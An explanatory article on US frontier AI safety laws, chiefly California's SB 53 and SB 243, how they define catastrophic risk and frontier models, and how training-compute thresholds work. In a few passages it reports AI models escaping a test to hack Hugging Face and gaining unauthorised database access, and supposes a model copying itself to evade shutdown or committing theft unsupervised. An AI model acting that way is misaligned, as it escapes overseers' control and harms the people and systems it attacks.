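# Regulating catastrophic risks from frontier AI models separately from deepfakes, child safety and election harms

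## Frontier models and the two kinds of AI law

Legislators in the United States mostly regulate AI harms through two separate kinds of law. A frontier safety law places duties on the companies that build the AI models that require the most computing power, to reduce the risk of mass casualties or enormous economic damage. A harm-specific law covers one kind of content, conduct or product, such as sexual deepfakes (synthetic images or recordings of real people), fabricated recordings of election candidates, or chatbots that act as companions to children. It applies to models of any size.

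California enacted a law of each kind within two weeks in autumn 2025: Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on frontier models, and Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), on companion chatbots. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier safety laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Much of the dispute over keeping the two kinds of law separate is about a few technical terms.

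### Foundation models and frontier models

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers train the model on a very large number of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Whenever the output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program, called model weights. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. For that reason, SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they guard unreleased weights against tampering and theft.

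California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini meet all three conditions, while a program that only plays chess meets none.

In everyday use, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the list keeps changing. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven in May 2026, each from a different company. SB 53, however, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York and Illinois use the same figure, as does a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

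The two senses only partly overlap, because the legal threshold stays fixed as the technology advances. Maldonado names Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model to cross the threshold. Grok 3 is still a frontier model in law, but by May 2026 Sexton's list of state-of-the-art models included xAI's Grok 4.3 instead.

A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Sexton likens compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus, so 10^26 FLOPs would be a hundred trillion trillion bead movements. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts later rounds of training as well as the first.

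### Why the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models

A model with more weights can capture more patterns, and a larger set of training examples contains more patterns to capture. Doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the computation each example requires, and doubling the number of examples as well roughly doubles the total again. Training compute is therefore a crude measure of the combined size of a model and its training data.

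The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has been growing about fivefold a year. The main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the report estimates that the computing for a single frontier run costs about $500 million. Few companies can afford that, so a law that applies only above a very high compute threshold will for now cover only a few developers, as the legislators who chose the threshold intended.

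Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but there are exceptions. Bengio and colleagues write that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. They add that since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training (further training that refines a model after the main phase) and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question.

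Even so, the size of the main training run affects what post-training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models before and after post-training. Before post-training, a model often scores worse than one from another family that was trained with less compute, but the best attainable score after post-training rises with compute much more consistently.

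Outsiders can only partly check the relationship between training compute and accuracy, because companies often don't disclose their compute figures. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found a positive trend but had to leave out many of the strongest models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates.

### Developers, deployers and users

The developer of a model is the organisation that trains it. The deployer offers it to people in a product or service, and the user is the person who uses that product or service. One company may be both developer and deployer. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 and also runs ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Very often, though, they are different companies. A small firm can build a chatbot on a model it rents from a large one, and may never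 have access to the weights.

The statutes' terms can be confusing here. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party. SB 243 uses the term "operator", not "deployer", for the company that runs the chatbot service.

### SB 53 and SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 and SB 243 on October 13. Both acts define artificial intelligence in the same words, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, but they otherwise have little in common.

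SB 53 applies to anyone who trains or begins to train a frontier model, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must have one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help in making a biological weapon.

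The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), regulates operators that offer Californians chatbots able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It addresses content about suicide and self-harm, sexual material shown to minors, and users mistaking the chatbot for a human.

That is SB 243 as enacted in 2025. Two newer laws amend it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The more substantial one, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, adds independent child safety audits for chatbot operators, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

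### Four questions of scope

Every law of either kind has to specify which harms, models and actors it covers, and at which stage (training, release or use) its duties apply.

A statute can define the harms it covers by size, cause, or both. SB 53 uses both, so its definition of catastrophic risk excludes a billion-dollar loss from a cause the statute doesn't cover, as well as an AI-assisted poisoning that injures ten people. SB 243 sets no minimum size, so a single injured person can sue.

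Legislators deliberately used the compute threshold in SB 53 to limit which companies the law covers. In its findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted to track risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The threshold therefore reflects where legislators saw the danger in 2025.

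SB 243 covers chatbots based on what they do and never mentions compute. It applies to a companionship app built on a modest model, but not to a chatbot that only handles customer service, even if it runs on the largest model in the world. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because people use them for both work and company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that their makers may face lasting uncertainty about whether the law applies to them. If it does, a company that both trains a frontier model and runs such an assistant has duties under both acts.

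The two kinds of law can apply to different actors. A start-up that runs a companion app on a rented model is responsible for the app under SB 243, but would normally have no obligations under SB 53 because it did not train the model. SB 243 does not cover the company that trained the model unless that company also operates a companion chatbot. A legislature can also regulate the user instead of either company. Sexton's example is the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent but does not restrict the tool that made them.

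SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or at the moment of release. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which can begin before any customer has access. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied earlier. It required safety protocols and a shutdown capability before training began, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts. The two bills addressed much the same harm and the same sort of company, and the stage at which they applied was one of the main differences between them.

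SB 243 applies during use, as the conversation happens. Some statutes cover several stages. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with the Colorado AI Act, which as first passed covered both the development and deployment of "high-risk" systems.

### Why "near-term" is a loose label

People who write about AI policy usually call deepfakes, chatbot harms to children and election deception "near-term" harms, and contrast them with the "long-term" risk of catastrophe. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that researchers using these two terms were conflating at least four different things, though the labels suggest a difference in timing.

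Near-term and long-term AI concerns can differ in capability, impact, certainty and extremity. Capability refers to whether a concern is about today's systems or much more advanced ones, and impact refers to how soon the effects on society arrive. Certainty refers to how well the concern is understood, which is often all that "near-term" means. Extremity refers to how large and severe the harm would be. Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary separately. For example, an AI system in use today may entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, so the capability is near-term but the impact is long-term.

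Conflating them has led people to argue past one another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

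Cyberattacks are the strongest case against labelling catastrophic AI risks as distant. Hacking by AI is among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses, and by 2026 it was already happening. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These break-ins did not cause the casualties or losses needed to count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but nobody can say with confidence that an attack on that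 scale is decades away.

The harms can't be neatly divided by how certain they are, either. Bengio and colleagues, writing before those incidents, already listed both AI-generated media and cybersecurity as areas with robust empirical evidence. For some other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, they found that the evidence still came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The catastrophic causes listed in SB 53 are therefore unevenly documented, and one of them, cyberattacks, is among the well-documented harms, along with deepfakes.

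Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, but the harm need not be expected by any particular time. Suppose that in a single week a companion chatbot sends a fifteen-year-old messages that encourage self-harm, and a frontier model, acting without supervision, breaks into a payment network and drains more than a billion dollars from it. Both harms are near-term, but SB 243 covers the first and applies to the company that runs the chatbot. SB 53 covers the second, because of the size of the loss and how it happened, and applies to the company that trained the model.

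## What counts as a catastrophic risk in law

Three US states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. California's legislature wrote the definition for SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted it in 2026. In the copy of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- By developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, the developer would contribute materially to the harm.
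- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

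The act excludes risks from already public information, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm" instead of "catastrophic risk". The term covered mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and its list of causes ended with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

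New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier article with one that uses California's definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so California's SB 53 is the only one of the three now in force.

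Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as an attempt to make the three states' regime federal. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched those in the state laws but did not require the harm to come from a single incident. In July Obernolte introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026).

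| Text | Status | Size of harm | Single incident? | Causes | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | No | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; comparable grave harms | Public information; other software; harm not enabled by the developer |
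| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Expert-level weapons help; cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful oversight; evading control | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software; loss of equity value |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Effective January 1, 2027 | As SB 53 | Yes | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
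| SB 315 (Illinois) | Effective January 1, 2027 | As SB 53 | Yes | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Largely as the state laws | No | Largely as the state laws | Largely as the state laws |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | As SB 53 | Yes | As SB 53, but adds cyber weapons and covers weapons help that is "not publicly available" | As SB 53 |

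### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk was noticeably different two months before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection produced two staff analyses titled *SB 53* (2025), one of the July version and one of the September version that became law. Between the two versions, the bill's author accepted many amendments to address the concerns of opponents, including several technology trade associations.

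The July bill defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass harm from an incident involving a "dangerous capability", a separate term for a model's capacity to do one of four things. In September the drafters deleted that term and moved a shorter list into the definition of catastrophic risk, so the model now has to be doing one of the listed things rather than just being capable of it. The act still requires the largest developers to describe how they test whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which limits the effect of the change.

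Other amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the definition and added most of the exclusions. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers repeats the definition but still says "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", which may be an oversight or deliberate. An employee who assesses safety at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic risk from one of the company's smaller models, although the rest of the act doesn't apply to that model.

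One amendment widened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people in California's July bill to 50 in the September bill. New York's bill also set the threshold at 100 in July, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that both bills used 100 deaths or $1 billion as a trigger for reporting incidents. The September analysis lists more than a dozen ways in which the amendments narrowed California's bill, but doesn't explain this change. New York then adopted the threshold of 50 along with the rest of California's text.

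### A foreseeable and material risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk rather than a catastrophic event, so a developer has to look for such risks before anyone is harmed. SB 1047 instead defined the harm and, in separate provisions, required developers to take care to avoid an unreasonable risk of causing it.

"Foreseeable" excludes events that no competent developer could have anticipated, and "material" excludes risks too slight to matter. Without these words, almost any capable model would count as posing a catastrophic risk, since somebody can always imagine a way it could lead to disaster. In its findings in SB 53, the legislature similarly calls for care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

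The act defines neither word and sets no probability threshold. A developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of its model helping someone release a nerve agent must judge for itself whether that risk is material. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to similar vagueness in the whistleblower provisions, which protect reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis, they called the terms inherently subjective and pointed out that researchers working on new technology may disagree a good deal about what is risky.

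SB 53 requires developers to report harm that results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Read literally, this excludes a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, however many people it kills, because a risk must be foreseeable to count as catastrophic. The developer might still have to report the disaster on another ground, such as a loss of control that causes a death.

The FRONTIER Act keeps both words and separately defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is present or impending.

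### Material contribution

The model has to make a real difference to the harm, though it need not be the only or main cause. A chatbot does not materially contribute to a nerve agent attack if the attackers used it only to translate their emails. SB 1047 had a similar test, "caused or materially enabled".

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of SB 1047 covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This is a counterfactual test, which compares the world with the model to the world without it. SB 53 has no such general test, though some of its listed causes and exclusions have a similar effect. For instance, the exclusion for other software protects the developer of a model that is one component of a larger system when another component causes the damage.

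The contribution also has to come from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. "Storage" covers theft. If thieves steal model weights from a company's poorly guarded server and use them to attack a bank, the company's storage of the weights contributed to the attack even though the company never released the model. "Use" covers models that a company runs only internally.

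### A single incident

California's July bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The September bill, now in force, kept only "single incident". Suppose an unsupervised AI model defrauds 400,000 people of $3,000 each over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretence is one of the listed causes. The fraud would be large enough to count under the July wording because it is one scheme, but under the September wording it would probably count as 400,000 separate incidents, each far below the limit.

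A regulator could argue that the whole campaign was one incident, since none of the laws defines "incident". The argument would be stronger for a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), because a single release causes all the later damage. The courts would have to decide how long a single incident can last and how many victims it can have.

The June federal draft dropped the "single incident" requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. Under that wording, a regulator could add up thefts by many copies of a model working for unrelated users, as long as the copies acted without meaningful oversight. The law would then cover ordinary fraud once there was enough of it. The FRONTIER Act restored the requirement, which excludes accumulated small harms and brings the federal text back into line with state laws.

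California's drafters may have chosen the narrower phrase for a practical reason. A company can report an event within a fixed number of days of discovering it, but it would struggle to say on which day a year of small frauds became a catastrophe. However, the narrower phrase leaves out harms that build up through a very large number of similar interactions, as many AI harms do.

Dropping the phrase would do much less to bring deepfakes, companion chatbots or election deception under the definition. Even a thousand sexual deepfakes or messages encouraging self-harm would still need to fall under one of the listed causes, which they ordinarily don't.

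### The listed causes

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of academics and policy experts to report on frontier models. The group advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The July and September analyses both defend the list of causes on this basis, arguing that each listed capability would have required expert knowledge before frontier models. A search engine might direct someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making such a pathogen.

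This is a good argument for including weapons and cyberattacks, but a weak one for including theft by false pretence, since confidence tricksters have never needed much expertise. It doesn't apply to a model evading control, which was never something human experts did. A second argument in the same analyses, that a frontier model can act with little or no human prompting as earlier technologies could not, fits those two cases better. The list in effect combines two fears, that a model will help a person do something dangerous and that it will act dangerously with no person in charge.

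**Weapons.** The only weapons SB 53 covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. If a model teaches someone to build a conventional truck bomb that kills 80 people, that risk is not catastrophic under the act. The model's help must also be "expert-level", which excludes general chemistry that a student could explain.

The committee's evidence for this cause is uneven. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialised training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens, and methods of making them, within an hour. For chemical weapons, the analyses cite researchers who altered a drug-design AI system to favour toxic molecules and generated 40,000 candidate agents in six hours. SB 53 would not have applied to that system, because it was a specialised tool rather than a foundation model.

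The FRONTIER Act uses "assistance that is not publicly available" where California's law uses "expert-level". A simple but unpublished tip therefore meets the federal test but not California's. Patient coaching through a published procedure is arguably expert-level help, but whether it is "publicly available" depends on whether the phrase refers to the facts or to the coaching. The phrase is also unclear when many people can download a free model that gives the same help, because the help is then in a sense available to the public.

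**Cyberattacks and crimes.** The July bill listed any model able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted version requires the model to carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a criminal gang directs a frontier model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack does not count under this cause, however much damage it does. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to its list of weapons, so a model's help to human hackers can count, but its definitions do not specify what makes software a cyber weapon.

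The range of crimes covered has also narrowed. SB 1047 included any offence in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model acted with "limited" human oversight. The July version of SB 53 listed extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony, again with limited human intervention. The version in force covers only murder, assault, extortion and theft committed without meaningful human oversight.

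The statute refers to conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. The drafters needed wording like this because a model is not a legal person and nobody knows how to establish whether it has a criminal state of mind. But a fatal mistake still doesn't count as murder under this wording. An AI model running a chemical plant might misread a sensor and release a gas that kills 60 workers. A human who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence or of no crime at all, and the statute's list of crimes doesn't include negligence.

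**Evading control.** This cause requires neither a crime nor a weapon. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers to avoid a shutdown, the traffic disables a hospital network, and 60 patients die. This would count if the model evaded its developer's control and the deaths arose from the incident. "Evading" is not defined either, so it is unclear how far a model must go beyond ignoring an instruction.

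SB 53 has no catch-all like the one in SB 1047. Its closed list gives developers a clearer idea of what to test for, but the law can't be applied to a kind of catastrophe that the legislature didn't think of. The list also omits some risks that were already well known. The September analysis discusses deepfake pornography, cloned voices in financial scams, mass political persuasion, biased outputs and job losses as risks of frontier models, but the definition it then turns to covers none of them as such. Frontier models can contribute to all of these harms, but legislators chose to leave them out of the frontier safety laws.

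### The exclusions

The public-information rule also applies the idea of marginal risk. If a substantially similar account is already available from a source other than a foundation model, the developer is not responsible for the information merely because its model repeats it. Without the phrase "other than a foundation model", a developer could excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

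SB 1047's version of this exclusion was narrower in one respect, because it covered only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from elsewhere. SB 53 excludes any publicly accessible information, which might include a paper in an obscure journal that few people could find or follow. Both bills, however, exclude information, and a model that answers a novice's questions, spots errors and suggests what to try next does more than repeat a paper. The analyses' comparison with a search engine suggests that the committee had this kind of help in mind.

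SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude lawful federal activity, such as a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. SB 1047's definition of critical harm had no such exception. A state already has limited power to regulate the federal government, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The exclusion has a different significance in the FRONTIER Act because Congress could regulate federal agencies. Neither text excludes unlawful federal activity or anything a state government does.

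Under the equity rule, a fall in share price does not count as property damage. The rule matters because SB 53 defines property as tangible or intangible, and shares are intangible property. Suppose an AI model, acting alone, hacks a listed company worth $40 billion. Repairs cost $30 million, but the share price drops by 5 percent and shareholders lose $2 billion on paper. The rule counts only the $30 million, which is far below the limit. Without it, a modest attack on almost any very large company could qualify as a catastrophe.

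It is less clear whether lost business counts toward the $1 billion limit. The July bill referred to damage to "rights in money or property", but the final act refers only to damage to or loss of property. A cyberattack that closes factories for a month may cost far more in missed sales than in ruined equipment. If missed sales are not property, such an attack could cause total losses well above $1 billion without reaching the limit.

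### Are 50 people and $1 billion principled limits?

According to the July analysis, the threshold is high so that "only the most dire situations are captured". This justifies a high number, but not any particular one. In little more than a year, the money figure rose from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53, and the casualty figure went from an undefined "mass casualties" to 100 and then to 50. If these figures had been based on a calculation, they would probably have changed less, or at least for a stated reason.

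The $1 billion damage limit is roughly comparable to the casualty limits if only deaths are counted. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of regulation. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $650 million and 100 deaths to $1.3 billion, so $1 billion lies between the two casualty limits that California considered. But SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, although summaries of the act, including the committee's own, often mention only deaths. A chemical release that seriously injures 51 people but kills none is therefore over the limit.

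Disasters with no connection to AI exceed these limits fairly often. The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, which is above California's final limit and below its earlier one. The explosion in the port of Beirut in 2020 killed more than 200 and caused billions of dollars in damage. If an unsupervised AI model had caused either disaster through an error in directing the aircraft or keeping the port's inventory of explosives, SB 53 would not treat it as the result of a catastrophic risk. The harm would be large enough, but the model would not have helped with a listed weapon, attacked a computer system, committed anything like murder or evaded control.

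The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 is the reverse case, because it plausibly had a listed cause but did far less than the required harm. The list of causes therefore excludes industrial accidents, and the harm threshold excludes minor hacks. The list matters more than the threshold in separating frontier safety laws from harm-specific laws. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to five would still exclude most deepfakes and most harm to children from chatbots, while adding causes to the list could bring some of them in if the incident were large enough.

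The exact numbers also matter less before an incident than after one. A developer testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen can't predict whether an outbreak would injure 45 people or 55, so for testing, "more than 50" effectively means mass casualties. After an incident, the casualties have to be counted, and the difference between 50 and 51 can decide whether the harm qualifies.

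Only a legislature can adjust the casualty and damage limits. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the compute and revenue thresholds, but not the casualty or damage figures. SB 53 also doesn't adjust its dollar amounts for inflation, as SB 1047 would have done each year. At 3 percent annual inflation, the $1 billion property limit will be worth about $744 million in today's money in ten years, so it will slowly become easier to reach.

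## Training compute as the test of which models are covered

A frontier safety law needs a rule for which models it covers, as well as a definition of catastrophic risk. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a wider category than catastrophic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

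### Why legislators chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Capability would be a more direct test, but Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it or even released it. By then someone may have stolen the model or done serious harm with it.

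The hardware for a run of this size is also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or two months on 50,000 chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, so governments could in principle track where large numbers of chips go. But a regulator would find it harder to see how the chips are used, because the same 50,000 could train twenty smaller models or answer customers' questions. In practice, the regulator would depend heavily on the developer's own figures.

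The threshold also spares small firms, since companies below it have no compliance costs. Belfield argues that for companies above it, these costs are a small fraction of what they spend on development. His case depends on more compute continuing to produce better models, and he concedes that significant improvements in algorithms would weaken it.

### The arithmetic for language models

A "dense" language model uses all of its parameters (another word for weights) on every piece of text. For such a model, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

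operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more.

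Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, uses the same figure. The model's training compute is below the European threshold and about a sixteenth of the American one.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26, operations, so it is a frontier model. If its developer stopped at 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 and the law would not cover the model, although it would probably be only slightly weaker. Any fixed threshold tempts developers to stop just below it.

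Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the formula uses the number of parameters active per token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time takes about as much compute to train as a dense model with 50 billion parameters, so its advertised size is a poor indicator of whether the law covers it.

### An image generator used for deepfakes

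The formula doesn't fit image generators well, but chip time provides another estimate of their compute. Stable Diffusion is a useful example because anyone can download its weights, and people have adapted it to make sexual images of real people. The developers' model card for the first version, from 2022, reports 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can do up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, which gives a total of 1.7 × 10^23 operations at full speed. No training run keeps its chips at full speed, and at a more realistic 30 percent the total is about 5 × 10^22.

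The American threshold is 2,000 times as high. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, it would be almost 600 times as high. Later image generators also fall below it. Epoch AI puts Stable Diffusion 3 below 10^23, and in mid-2025 it found no image model above even 10^25. Video generators come closer. Epoch thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably exceed 10^25, but it bases this on the quality of their output and the companies' resources.

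| Model | Training compute (operations) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, first version | About 5 × 10^22 | 0.05% |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |
| Grok 4, the largest known training run | About 5 × 10^26 | 500% |

Adapting an image generator to one victim adds very little training compute. Training Stable Diffusion on photos of a classmate's face for ten hours on a single A100 adds at most about 10^19 operations, or one ten-millionth of the threshold.

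A legislature couldn't solve this by lowering the threshold. Covering the first Stable Diffusion would require a threshold of about 5 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025, so a law with that threshold would cover hundreds of models, many of them useless for making deepfakes. It would still miss the next image generator that needed slightly less compute. The harm of a sexual deepfake depends on whom it shows and whether that person consented, not on training compute, which is the clearest reason why a compute threshold cannot define the scope of a deepfake law.

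### What counts towards the total

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts later training as well as the original run. The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would therefore become a frontier model only during reinforcement learning.

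The rule is harder to apply when two companies are involved. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a day. The new model is above the threshold because its total includes the original run, even though the start-up paid for almost none of that compute. The definitions don't make clear whether the start-up has thereby "trained" a frontier model and become a frontier developer.

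Neither text mentions failed experiments, the compute another model used to write the training data, or the compute a model uses to answer questions.

Legislators have combined the compute threshold with financial tests. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 instead uses a revenue test, applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives text uses both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Only very large developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safety measures are adequate.

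Because a company has to meet both tests, a laboratory that spends $3 billion on training and sells nothing is not a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It isn't one under SB 53 either. The financial tests are good at protecting firms that can't afford compliance staff, but this laboratory could easily afford them, and it might be running a very capable model internally.

### How many models exceed each threshold

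Nobody outside the companies has a complete current count. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that might have reached that level. Only two have estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the Claude figure speculative. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's.

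These estimates may be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and many took far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

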